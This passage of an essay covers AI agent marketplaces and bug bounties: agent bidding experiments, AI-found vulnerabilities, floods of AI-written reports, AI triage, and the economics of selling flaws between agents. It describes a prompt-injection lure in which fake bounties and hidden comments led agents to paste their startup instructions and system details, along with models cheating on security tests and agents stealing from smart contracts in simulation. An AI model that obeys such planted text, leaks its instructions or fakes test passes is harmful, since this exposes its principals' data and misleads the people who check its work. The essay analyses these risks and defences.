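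*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) shows why prices might do better. Suppose a cheap model costs 1 cent per attempt and can solve 60 percent of tasks, while an expensive one costs 5 cents and can solve 90 percent. Suppose also that each can predict perfectly which tasks it can solve, and that their failures are independent. The cheap model then takes the tasks it can solve, and the expensive one takes those it can solve from the rest. Together they solve 96 percent of tasks at an average cost of 2.4 cents. Sending every task to the expensive model would solve 90 percent at an average cost of 5 cents.

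The six models that Fradkin and Krishnan tested were not very good at predicting their own performance. Each model estimated its chances of success on 93 software tasks before attempting them. They all solved between 75 and 81 percent, but their average estimates ranged from 61 to 93 percent. They were worse at predicting how many tokens they would use. Gemini 3 Pro Preview predicted about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000.

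In a live test on 50 of these tasks, a market of six models solved 29, while GPT-5.2 working alone solved 24. The market used a third more tokens, partly because several models had to read each task before bidding. It could pass a failed task to a different model, which probably helped more than the prices did. The same six models solved 27 when a manager assigned the tasks, and a second run of the market solved only 23. The two market runs differed from each other by more than either differed from the managed run, so this test doesn't settle whether a market or a manager works better.

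Krishnan also ran a small test on 15 coding, reasoning and writing tasks, described in Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*. In that test, the market did as well as a single model and beat the manager at a quarter of the cost.

| Test | Single model | Manager | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, Gemp and colleagues | 69.2% | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| 50 software tasks, Fradkin and Krishnan | 24 solved | 27 solved | 29 and 23 solved |
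| 15 mixed tasks, Strange Loop Canon | 7.2 out of 10, $1.69 | 6.7 out of 10, $5.33 | 7.2 out of 10, $1.34 |

The managers in these tests did different jobs. Krishnan's manager split each task into pieces, sent them to three workers, and criticised and revised the answers, which explains much of the cost. The manager in *MarketBench* only chose a worker for each task, which makes it cheaper and harder for a market to outperform.

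The maths result is the strongest evidence for using prices, because the difference is unlikely to be due to chance and the two systems made similar numbers of revisions. But the bidders had been trained to value their turns, while the manager had only a prompt, so a trained manager might have done as well.

Inside a company, a manager also has the advantage of seeing every agent's prompt and record. Bids add little unless the bidders have information that the manager lacks. They are more useful when the agents belong to different companies that keep their costs and tools secret. A simple way to improve poor bids is to tell each model its past success rate. When Fradkin and Krishnan did this, the market solved 28 of the 50 tasks.

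### Earning without helping

The bucket brigade gives some protection against useless middlemen. Suppose a fourth agent joins the maths team and only rephrases the solver's work. To get a turn before the checker, it has to bid more than 8. The checker then pays it 8, so it loses money every time. It can profit only if its rewording attracts a higher bid than the original would have.

The protection depends on an accurate final reward. If the grader accepts wrong answers that look convincing, a checker that submits them will earn well and pay solvers well for producing them.

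Overconfidence can pay as well. Fradkin and Krishnan simulated auctions in which a failed job cost the model a $2 penalty. A model that succeeds with probability p, and whose computing costs c, breaks even with a bid of

(c + 2(1 − p)) / p

Gemini and GPT-5.2 both solved 80.6 percent of the tasks, but Gemini estimated its chance of success at 93 percent on average, while GPT-5.2 estimated 63 percent. Leaving out computing costs, those estimates give bids of about 15 cents for Gemini and $1.16 for GPT-5.2. No buyer in the simulation would pay more than $1. Gemini won 85 percent of its auctions and earned 30 cents per task, while GPT-5.2 won 5 percent and earned less than a cent. In the live test's second run, Gemini's aggressive bids crowded out models better suited to the work.

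Flat fees create a related problem, as when the translation agent saved money by using a weaker model. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) simulated a freelance market where agents could either bid for jobs or spend a round improving their skills. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the work, 15 percent, and its winning bids averaged 55 percent of the client's budget. Agents bid lower and trained less when the platform published past winning prices, but they trained more and gave clients better value when pay depended on quality.

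Work can also become concentrated in a few agents, because software can do many jobs at once. Chiu and colleagues measured inequality in runs with simple random bidders, on a scale from 0 (every agent gets the same amount) to 1 (one agent gets everything). Inequality was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types, because more agents could find a speciality when there were more types.

Finally, agents can collude. Qi and colleagues show that bankruptcy removes a colluding group only if every part of it that could survive loses money dealing with outsiders. Payments within the group cancel out. In the maths team, a checker that has 1 credit left per task after paying its own rent could use that credit to pay the rent of a partner that does nothing. The rules of Economy of Minds don't provide for such gifts, but agents with ordinary wallets could make them.

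## Bounties for vulnerabilities that agents post or collect

The agents in Economy of Minds earn credits that nobody can spend, but an agent that finds a vulnerability can bring in real money. A vulnerability is an error in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent. Many companies pay a bounty to whoever first sends them a valid report of one.

Companies have paid for vulnerabilities that AI agents found, and the money went to the people or firms that ran the agents. Software judges many reports, but people usually approve the rewards. There is no confirmed case of one agent paying another for a vulnerability with no person in between.

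### How a bounty programme works

Suppose customers of the furniture importer's web shop can read other people's invoices by changing a number in the page's address. If she has a bounty programme, perhaps on a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, it would work like this:

1. **Scope.** The importer publishes a list of what researchers may test and which flaws count. Under the rules described in Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, for example, a single request that crashes the software company's product counts, but thousands of requests that overwhelm it don't.
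2. **Report.** A researcher describes the flaw and the steps that trigger it, often with a short program called a proof of concept.
3. **Reproduction.** Someone on the importer's side repeats the steps to see whether the flaw is real, and checks whether anyone reported it earlier. A second report of the same flaw usually earns nothing.
4. **Severity.** The importer rates the flaw low, medium, high or critical, depending on how much harm an attacker could do with it.
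5. **Payment.** The reward depends mainly on the severity. The code-hosting company GitHub (2026) pays $250, $2,000, $5,000 or $10,000 for the four levels in its public programme.

Security teams spend much of their time on triage, which means checking and rating reports. Elastic estimates that a typical report takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes.

The researcher has less protection than a seller on OKX AI, because no escrow holds the money and the company that owes the reward also decides whether the report is valid. A company that refuses to pay for good reports may stop receiving them.

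### Payments for flaws that agents found

An AI tool made by the company XBOW became the first non-human to top HackerOne's US ranking, with 285 reported vulnerabilities, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, credits this to checking each finding with fixed tests instead of using a language model to judge whether it is real. For example, a test might check whether the tool read a file that should have been secret.

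Agents other than XBOW's also submit vulnerability reports. SecurityBrief, citing HackerOne's 2025 figures, reports that fully autonomous agents had submitted more than 560 valid reports, with a success rate of 49 percent. Bounty programmes on the platform paid out $81 million in total, including rewards for work by people. HackerOne (2025) also recorded a 540 percent rise in reports of prompt injection, so researchers increasingly earn bounties for attacking AI systems as well as for using them to find vulnerabilities.

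The agents don't keep the rewards. HackerOne now verifies the identity of anyone who submits a report to a bounty programme (Lee, 2026, *Navigating the AI Wave*). A person or company therefore has to be responsible for each account, and the agent works as their tool.

A valid report can also fail to earn a bounty because someone else reported the flaw first. Dria's *KAI Finds Signature Bypass in Coinbase's x402 Protocol* describes how the developer's own agent found a flaw in the software that facilitators use to check x402 payments. An attacker could have forged payment permissions for certain wallets without their secret keys. Coinbase's programme confirmed the flaw but closed the report as a duplicate. Duplicates are likely to become more common as more people run similar models on the same code.

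In most cases a person and a model share the work, and it is hard to tell who did what. Wordfence, a WordPress security company, asks researchers whether they used AI for their vulnerability reports. Its *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) shows that the share of reports that disclosed AI use rose from 16 percent in the first week of full tracking to about 66 percent by spring 2026. Wordfence pays the same either way, so researchers have no financial reason to lie. But the disclosure doesn't distinguish between a researcher who had AI polish a paragraph and one who had an agent do the whole job.

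### BountyBench and what has overtaken it

In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the dollar value of agents' security work. They collected 40 vulnerabilities from 25 open-source systems. Each vulnerability had earned someone a bounty of between $10 and $30,485, and they used these bounties as the dollar values. Agents had to find a vulnerability, write an attack for one they were told about, or repair one.

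OpenAI's Codex CLI with the o3 model was the best agent at finding vulnerabilities. With up to three attempts at each task, it found five of the 40 (12.5 percent), worth $3,720. Codex did much better at repair, fixing 90 percent with either o3 (worth $14,152) or the smaller o4-mini (worth $14,422). Neither model can have repaired the flaw with the largest bounty, because that bounty alone was $30,485.

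Adding up the dollar value of bounties gives serious flaws more weight than trivial ones, but lets a few large bounties dominate the total. Nobody paid the agents these amounts.

The models in BountyBench date from early 2025, and newer ones find unknown flaws in software that experts have already searched thoroughly. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that examines important open-source projects, emailed 45 claimed vulnerabilities to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The email rated 44 of them low severity and one medium, according to curl's creator (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). By 14 November, the project had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the rest ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week, November 14, 2026*).

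Five out of 45 seems a reasonable result, given that these were new flaws in a project that many other people were searching with AI at the same time, and no bounty was on offer.

### The flood of reports in 2026

Curl stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026 because of what Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, calls junk submissions, many of them written by AI and describing flaws that didn't exist. Even so, by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double the rate of earlier years.

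The reports also got better. Curl confirmed about 15 to 16 percent of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI came into common use, and many of the others described real bugs. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. The project had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI. During one stretch that month, it received about ten new reports a day (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*).

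Ending the bounty may have driven away some people who only wanted money, but better models arrived around the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Curl's experience does show that people will send large numbers of reports for free, some perhaps for credit or to advertise their tools. A company that cuts its rewards therefore can't count on having fewer reports to check.

Other programmes saw similar growth. According to Lee, HackerOne received 130 percent more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Elastic received 1,390 in the first half of the year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, though most were false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. A maintainer of Node.js, software for running JavaScript on servers, describes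 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all written by AI, in Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026).

IT Brew reports that the database company Turso closed its programme in May, complaining that a bad report takes perhaps a minute to generate and hours to answer. An accurate report can take even longer to handle, because someone has to repair the flaw. *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости* (Antipov, 2026) cites HackerOne data showing that, in the year to March 2026, reports rose 76 percent and the useful share stayed about the same, but the backlog of confirmed, unrepaired vulnerabilities grew more than 21-fold.

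Curl responded by no longer keeping most flaws secret. Since 26 October, researchers have had to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help check and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that attackers will have slightly more time to exploit these flaws. He estimates that more than 90 percent of submissions in recent years were below high severity.

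### Programmes that paused or changed their rewards

Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounties in April, according to Computing. HackerOne had already paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for finding and fixing flaws in open-source software. Until then, the programme had spent 80 percent of its money on discoveries and 20 percent on repairs, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. That division made sense when flaws were hard to find, but HackerOne said that AI had changed the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. The programme later returned with much lower rewards.

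The figures below come from Antipov, except GitHub's old rewards, which come from The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).

| Programme | Earlier reward | Later reward |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Bug Bounty, critical | $9,250 | $2,257 |
| Internet Bug Bounty, medium | $1,843 | $297 |
| GitHub public programme, critical | $20,000 to $30,000 or more | $10,000 |
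| Intel, critical hardware flaw | up to $100,000 | none |

Intel still accepts reports but stopped paying for them in September. It gave no reason, and Antipov cautions against blaming AI directly.

GitHub moved its best rewards to a permanent invitation-only programme. A medium-severity flaw earns $2,000 in the public programme and $7,500 in the private one. Researchers can qualify for the private programme with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. A newcomer's first four medium flaws would earn $8,000, and the next four would earn $30,000 in the private programme. Newcomers can submit at most four reports before they have to show a good record.

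This gives a researcher's reputation a cash value, as the public ratings in ERC-8004 were meant to do. It works better here because GitHub bases the record on flaws its own engineers have confirmed, and HackerOne's identity checks make it harder to start again under a new name.

Some rewards are rising. OpenAI raised its maximum to nearly $172,000 in November, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, said that payments to researchers rose 26 percent in the first half of 2026. She expects routine flaws to earn less and people to keep an advantage with flaws that depend on how a business works, such as a refund process that customers can abuse. Her company profits from bounties, so she has reason to be optimistic,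 but the Internet Bug Bounty's new rewards fit her account, since it cut medium rewards by 84 percent and critical ones by 76 percent.

### Software that judges reports

Companies also use AI to process the reports that AI helps to write. Lee says that HackerOne's agents now process close to half of all submissions, closing clear cases such as spam and duplicates. By HackerOne's own measure, the agents are at least as accurate as its human analysts on these simpler verdicts. A person reviews any automatic closure that a researcher comments on.

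The agents that Elastic built for its own programme take on harder cases. They receive only the reports that HackerOne's AI has let through, and handle each one in stages:

1. An agent running on Claude summarises the claim, checks it against Elastic's rules and asks who could realistically carry out the attack. An attack that only an administrator can perform may give the administrator no new power.
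2. A second agent, also running on Claude, rates the severity before it sees the first agent's rating, then looks for mistakes in the analysis. If the two fundamentally disagree, the report goes to a person.
3. For reports worth testing, an agent sets up a temporary copy of the product and tries the attack. The machine deletes itself after 30 minutes. About 70 percent of reports never get this far, because the analysis recommends rejecting them.
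4. A security engineer reads the results and decides what to do.

The process costs about $2 per report. An engineer spending 45 minutes on each of the 1,390 reports from the first half of 2026 would need about 1,040 hours, or more than half a working year.

Elastic's agents agreed with its engineers on 85 percent of 764 old reports. That rate is less impressive if most reports are invalid. At curl, where about 15 percent of reports turn out to be vulnerabilities, a program that rejected everything would also be right about 85 percent of the time. Elastic may accept a larger share of reports, but the software's precision is more informative. It was 68 percent on an earlier sample of 300 reports, after five rounds of improvements. By the usual definition of precision, engineers had rejected about a third of the reports the software would have accepted.

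In testing, the second agent caught problems in roughly 15 percent of cases. But since both agents run on Claude, they may share some blind spots, as the paired evaluators in the tests of ERC-8183 did.

A report can also contain an attack on the software that reads it. Elastic considers prompt injection the most likely threat. For instance, a report's description could hide instructions to raise the severity or approve a bounty. Elastic's agents therefore can't message researchers or use the company's HackerOne account. They write their findings to a file, and separate software posts these as an internal comment. Fooling both agents would not be enough, because an attacker would also have to get past the engineer.

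Other companies divide the work between software and staff in about the same way. HackenProof's *AI-Powered Bug Bounty Triage* describes an assistant that checks a report against the rules, looks for duplicates and drafts a decision. At Bugcrowd, a staff member reviews every submission that the company's software has assessed.

### Software that pays

Letting software make the payment as well is technically easy. In a demonstration by the start-up Locus, an agent scores small pieces of work and pays the contributors without anyone's approval, within limits such as $50 per payment and $500 a day. Someone who learned to fool this agent could take up to $500 a day until its owner noticed.

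The demonstration involved ordinary small tasks, and no bounty programme is known to pay for vulnerabilities this way. There is also less to gain from automatic approval, because an hour of human review costs little compared with a $10,000 reward. It would save more on the lowest-paid reports, where programmes are already cutting rewards.

### Has one agent paid another for a vulnerability?

The closest published claim is in Cryptogenesis's *An AI agent completed two bounties autonomously* (2026). On 16 May 2026, a program calling itself Panini connected to Cryptogenesis's job board and submitted reviews of two crypto tokens. Panini concluded that one token was probably a "pump-and-dump", a scheme to inflate a token's price and then sell. Cryptogenesis's software accepted both reviews and credited Panini with 100 AIGEN, a token the platform issues itself.

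Panini looked up the tokens in existing security databases and reported what it found, so this was far from a bounty for a vulnerability. Cryptogenesis doesn't know who ran Panini. Its evidence that no person was involved is a server log with a few minutes of requests, which a plain script or someone typing commands could have sent. Cryptogenesis itself thought the reviews read like formatted output from the databases.

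How the reviews passed also shows a risk of automatic payment. The software was supposed to accept only four verdicts, such as "SAFE" or "DANGER", but Panini had written "HIGH RISK" in one review and "Exercise extreme caution" in the other. An automatic maintenance program detected the mismatch and changed the rule to accept any verdict of at least four characters. Both reviews then passed, although neither version of the rule checked whether a verdict was correct.

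Projects built for this kind of trade have produced little so far. On BountyBook, agents can both post and claim tasks, a model judges the results and an escrow contract pays. As of February 2026, it had paid out $2 in total (patrulo, 2026, *BountyBook*). gokhan-memex's project page for AgentBounty describes a plan to use deposits to penalize reviewers who give bad verdicts, but the project has no working bounties.

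An agent can buy information about vulnerabilities. Novadyne charges one cent through x402 to check whether a buyer's software contains any known flaws. But Novadyne is a company, not an agent, and the flaws it reports are already public.

A private sale between agents could have happened without anyone else knowing. A blockchain would show the payment but not what it was for, and neither agent's owner would have much reason to announce it. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no such sale has happened, but stronger evidence that there is no open market, because its participants would have to advertise.

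HackAgent (2025), a prototype from a programming contest, comes closer to such a market in its design. Owners put up their own agents as targets and set a goal for attackers, such as getting past a content filter. Attackers try by hand or with software, and a model judges whether they have succeeded. Each attempt, including junk, costs a small fee, which is paid through x402 and added to the bounty. At one cent per attempt, 5,000 attempts would add $50.

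Charging per attempt could also help with the flood of reports, although honest researchers would have to pay for their failed attempts too. The judge is the weak point, because the attackers specialise in misleading models and may find the judge easier to mislead than the target. HackAgent supports only agents that chat, and there is no sign that it became a working market.

### When the offer of payment is the attack

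By the spring of 2026, some agents were searching GitHub for paid work. One repository, OpenAgents, offered thousands of dollars for small repairs, such as $8,000 to fix a fault in a login check and $9,000 to fix a number that could grow too large. Many of the tasks also had the odd requirement that contributors paste in all the text their agent had received before its first message from a user, along with details such as its operating system and home folder.

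The repository's rules included a visible notice that the bounties were symbolic and part of an academic study, and that nobody would use the submitted code. Hidden comments around the notice instructed automated systems to ignore it and continue. These comments were visible to agents reading the raw file but not to people reading the rules on GitHub's website.

In May, someone posted a warning to agents that they wouldn't get paid, and the repository's software immediately closed and locked it. Between then and late June, the repository received more than 3,000 new discussions and code submissions, judging by GitHub's sequential numbering. Some were complaints or spam, but many came from agents looking for money.

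Several agents followed the task instructions. One pasted in part of its startup instructions, and another listed its system software and network settings. A third described its role as "GitHub money-making digital employee". One account later requested the deletion of two submissions because they contained private data. When agents submitted work, the repository's software rejected it with a message saying they could try again within two hours.

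A thief could use the study's method of offering a bounty and asking for private data. Ordinary prompt injection has to turn an agent away from its job, and a well-trained model may notice the conflict. A bounty offer fits the job of an agent whose principal told it to earn money, so the request for private data looks like another requirement for payment, such as a file format. A thief could also ask for a password or have the agent install a program "to run the tests". The thief never has to pay the bounty, and the agent's principal pays for the computing time.

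Escrow would show that the money exists, but a thief who also judged the work could still reject it and keep the data, as a dishonest buyer can under ERC-8183.

The warning posted in May advised agents to read the rules in full, check that the project had paid at least one bounty, and avoid repositories less than 30 days old. At least one agent made a similar check elsewhere and withdrew two submissions after finding that the project hadn't accepted any code for over a year. A thief could get around the age and payment checks by waiting a month and paying a bounty to a second account of their own.

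Limiting what the agent can give away is safer. A bounty-hunting agent doesn't need its principal's passwords or main wallet to repair a login check, so it can work on a separate machine that holds neither. Its software can also block any submission that contains the agent's startup instructions, or hold it for human review.

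## A hypothetical sale of a vulnerability from one agent to another

The following sale is a thought experiment, since nobody has confirmed a real one between agents. A maintainer, the person or group responsible for a piece of software, has an agent that offers $5,000 for a vulnerability in it. Another company's agent has to decide whether to look for one. A search costs $50 in model time and has a 2 percent chance of success. If the agent finds a vulnerability, there is an 80 percent chance that the maintainer accepts the report and pays. The expected reward is

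0.02 × 0.80 × $5,000 = $80

so the search pays, with an average profit of $30.

Most searches still earn nothing. An agent that spends $500 on ten searches has an 85 percent chance of losing it all, so the offer suits a company that can afford hundreds of searches.

The maintainer could also run the searches itself. At $50 a try, each vulnerability would cost it $2,500 on average, half the bounty. Offering the $5,000 bounty makes sense if outside agents can find flaws that the maintainer's own agent would miss, or if the maintainer wants to pay only for results.

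### Four copies of one model

Now suppose four companies run copies of the same model, and the copies would either all find the same vulnerability or all miss it. The maintainer pays only for the first report. If all four search, each has a one in four chance of being first, so its expected reward falls to $20 and it loses $30 on average. If every copy works this out and decides not to search, the vulnerability stays in the program, although a single search would have been worth its cost.

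A copy that knew the others would not search could expect $80 from searching. If two searched, each would expect $40, which is less than the $50 cost. The best arrangement is therefore for exactly one copy to search, but identical copies have no obvious way to decide which. If each chooses at random, then in equilibrium each searches about 31 percent of the time, because the expected return from searching then equals the cost. That leaves a 23 percent chance that nobody searches.

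Real copies of a model find only some of the same vulnerabilities, because the same model can give different answers on different runs. If the other three copies would also find a share s of what one copy finds, that copy's expected reward is 80 − 60s dollars, and searching is profitable as long as s is below one half.

Linux developers have seen this overlap grow. In April, Willison (2026) quoted the developer Willy Tarreau, who said that the project's security list now received five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, and that duplicates were arriving daily for the first time. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*, the project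 now requires people to report AI-found bugs in public. None of these accounts gives the share of duplicates, so they don't establish whether it is above one half.

Similar models may also miss the same flaws. In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, HackerOne's Sprague (2026) gives this as a reason to hire people, but it is an equally good reason to use a less common model.

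### Shared rewards and assigned areas

Splitting the bounty removes the reward for being fast but doesn't make searching worthwhile, because each copy would get $1,250 for a find, and 1.6 percent of that is still $20. The maintainer could pay all four copies in full, but that would cost $20,000 for one vulnerability, and someone could run 40 copies to collect 40 bounties.

Dividing the program among the copies works better. If each copy searches a different quarter, and the chance of a flaw is the same in each, a search costs $12.50 and has an expected reward of $20. Each copy has an expected profit of $7.50, and together they search the whole program once.

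*Multi-Round Cooperative Search Games with Multiple Players* (Korman and Rodeh, 2018) studies a similar problem, in which several searchers look for a treasure hidden in one of many boxes. Assigning each searcher its own boxes gives the best chance of success, but if one searcher drops out, nobody checks its boxes. A searcher also has a reason to check someone else's promising box first, because its own boxes will still be untouched when it returns to them.

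Another option is to give the finder the exclusive right to search nearby. *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025) describes an experiment in which players who found gold could get such a right to dig next to it. In software, this right would help an agent whose first find points to similar mistakes nearby.

Paying nothing for duplicate finds can spread out searchers who can't coordinate. *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (Collet and Korman, 2018) proves that this rule maximizes the expected value of what identical searchers find. Suppose two agents each choose between searching the login code, for an expected reward of $100, and the image code, for an expected reward of $30. If they split rewards for duplicates, both choose the login code, because half of $100 is more than $30. If duplicates earn nothing, each chooses the login code only 77 percent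 of the time, and the expected value of what they find rises from $100 to about $107.

This rule lowers each agent's expected reward from $50 to $23. Collet and Korman assume that every agent searches, but one with a $50 search cost would not. A dishonest maintainer could also avoid paying by submitting a duplicate itself.

### Arrow's information paradox

Suppose one agent does search and finds a vulnerability in the login code. Before paying, the maintainer's agent needs to know that the flaw is real, serious and new. The seller can prove this by revealing the flaw, but the maintainer can then repair it without paying the $5,000.

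The economist Kenneth Arrow described the general problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer doesn't know what information is worth until it has the information, and by then the buyer has acquired it for free. Giving only a hint may not help, because if the seller mentions the login code, the maintainer's agent can search that part alone for much less than $50.

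Arrow suggested that a buyer might go by the average value of similar information in the past. At curl, about 15 percent of reports turned out to be vulnerabilities. If a real vulnerability is worth $5,000 to a maintainer, the maintainer should then pay at most $750 for a report it hasn't seen. That is too little for an honest seller, who spends $2,500 on searches for each find, but plenty for a seller who makes reports up. As honest sellers leave, the average value of a report drops and the price falls further.

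### Escrow with an automatic test

The maintainer's agent could put the $5,000 in escrow, as buyers do under ERC-8183. The seller would then submit a demonstration, and software would run it against a copy of the program and release the money to the seller if the demonstration passed the test.

This stops the maintainer from accepting a report and then refusing to pay. But whoever runs the test can see the demonstration. A maintainer that controls the machine could copy the demonstration and report that the test failed. A smart contract on a public blockchain can't run the test in secret either, because anyone can read what happens there. The test also doesn't show whether someone reported the flaw earlier, or how much harm it could do.

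Agents may also pass the test without finding anything. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 22 models on security tasks and found that 37.1 percent of their passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Strict instructions reduced cheating but didn't end it.

Newer models cheat at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table below adds Gray Swan results reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

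Even a low rate of faking matters when few searches find a real vulnerability. The last column is based on the assumptions that 2 percent of searches find one, that the agent fakes a result in the other searches at its Gray Swan rate, and that the test accepts every fake.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Fakes among reports that pass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 28% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 35% |
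| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 67% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 90% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 97% |

A good test would catch many of the fakes, so a careful maintainer would face a smaller problem than the last column suggests. But agents may cheat more on security tasks than on ordinary ones. Reading an agent's full record of actions helps expose cheating, although the UK's AI Security Institute warns that its automated reader may miss some cases. A maintainer buying from a stranger may not get the record.

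### Sealed evaluation in secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose that the buyer's and seller's agents meet inside one. The name is a play on NDA, or non-disclosure agreement. Applied to the vulnerability, the sale would go like this:

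1. The maintainer gives its agent a maximum budget, and the seller gives its agent the vulnerability.
2. Inside the protected area, the seller's agent reveals the flaw, and the maintainer's agent examines it.
3. The two agents bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the hardware releases the flaw to the maintainer and the payment to the seller together. If either refuses, it deletes everything.

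The price here depends on what the seller could earn without the deal. If the flaw is worth ω to the buyer and the seller could get a fraction α of that elsewhere, the agents split the gain from trading equally, which gives a price of

P = ω(1 + α) / 2

If the flaw is worth $5,000 to the maintainer and the seller could get $1,000 for it elsewhere, α is 0.2 and the price is $3,000.

The agents can make mistakes without ruining the arrangement. The seller's agent rejects offers that are too low, and the budget limits how much the maintainer's agent can overpay. Stephenson and colleagues assume that errors don't depend on how complicated the information is. That may not hold for vulnerabilities, since a subtle flaw is harder to judge than an obvious one.

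Secure hardware can also fail. As a precaution, Stephenson and colleagues would split the secret among machines run by different providers, so that at least k of them would have to collude to read it. Let p be the chance of detecting a breach at any one provider and C the penalty each pays if caught. Collusion doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

kC(1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

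With a 50 percent chance of detection and a penalty of $1,000, one provider can protect a secret worth up to $1,000, while three providers can protect a secret worth up to $21,000. The secret's worth here is what a thief could gain from it, which may be far more than the bounty. The formula assumes that breaches are independent, but if all the machines use the same type of processor, one weakness could expose them all.

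The seller's agent also has to know that the hardware is real. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), a language model acting for the seller learns about the protected area from a prompt. A dishonest buyer could send the same explanation from an ordinary computer, so the seller's software should check the hardware directly before revealing anything.

The seller could use a cryptographic proof to show that the flaw has a certain property without revealing the flaw. But Stephenson and colleagues argue that the buyer may not know which properties to ask about. They imagine a buyer who wants a forklift, receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, and ends up with an elephant. Similarly, a maintainer might receive proof that a flaw exposes customer records, then learn after paying that it can be exploited only by someone who already has the administrator's password.

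### Reputation

The seller could reveal the flaw and trust the maintainer to pay, as researchers do in existing bounty programmes. This works if the maintainer needs future reports. Suppose each report is worth $3,000 more to the maintainer than it pays. Refusing to pay for a valid report saves $5,000, but the maintainer loses $6,000 if the refusal drives away two future reports.

The seller may find it hard to prove that a refusal was dishonest. The maintainer can say that someone else reported the flaw first, and this will often be true as more agents use similar models. The maintainer could publish a digital fingerprint of every report on arrival, so that it could later prove which came first without revealing the contents. Reputation would still give little protection against a maintainer that plans to close its project or has no record yet.

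### The seller's other options

A seller that gets no deal still knows about the vulnerability and can report it for free, keep quiet, look for another buyer or use it to steal.

In a 2025 study published by Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how much AI agents could steal from smart contracts, using simulated blockchains so that nobody lost money. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined 2,849 contracts with no known vulnerabilities. Both models found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left a profit of $109 per flaw. One flaw accounted for about $2,500 of the total, so the run would have made a large loss without it.

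Outsiders also found both flaws. A real attacker used one to take about $1,000 four days after the agents discovered it. The other put money at risk, which an anonymous volunteer rescued before the researchers could.

The simulated profit doesn't account for the risk of prison or the risk that another thief takes the money first. It also comes from models that are more than a year old. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by about 70 percent over four generations of Claude. If the whole search had cost 70 percent less, the same two flaws would have brought a profit of about $2,650.

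A $5,000 bounty is more than the average of $1,847 per flaw in this test. But in another test, on contracts that real thieves had attacked, Claude Opus 4.5 gained a simulated $3.5 million from a single case. Few maintainers could pay that much, so the law, the model's training and its principal's controls would have to keep the agent honest.

The option to steal also affects the price in sealed bargaining. If the seller could make $3,000 elsewhere instead of $1,000, the price of the $5,000 flaw would rise from $3,000 to $4,000. A seller could therefore profit from hinting that it might misuse the flaw, whereas a fixed bounty would give it no reason to.

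### False reports

False reports reduce the reward for honest work because they make real ones harder for reviewers to notice. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes this happening at Apple. Google has frozen its open-source bounty programme, and *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) connects the freeze with poorly researched AI reports. In the thought experiment, if the chance that the maintainer pays for a valid report falls from 80 percent to below 50 percent, the expected reward drops below $50 and honest agents stop searching, but an agent that spends only a few cents inventing a report can continue.

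A deposit would discourage invented reports. Suppose an agent must deposit $100 with each report, and the maintainer returns it if the report is valid. An honest agent rarely files a report, so deposits lost to wrongful rejections would cost it only about 40 cents per search. If the maintainer mistakenly accepts 1 percent of invented reports, each one earns an average of $50 but loses an average of $99 in deposits. However, keeping the deposits would give the maintainer a reason to reject valid reports, so someone else should hold them and judge disputes.

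### Planted vulnerabilities

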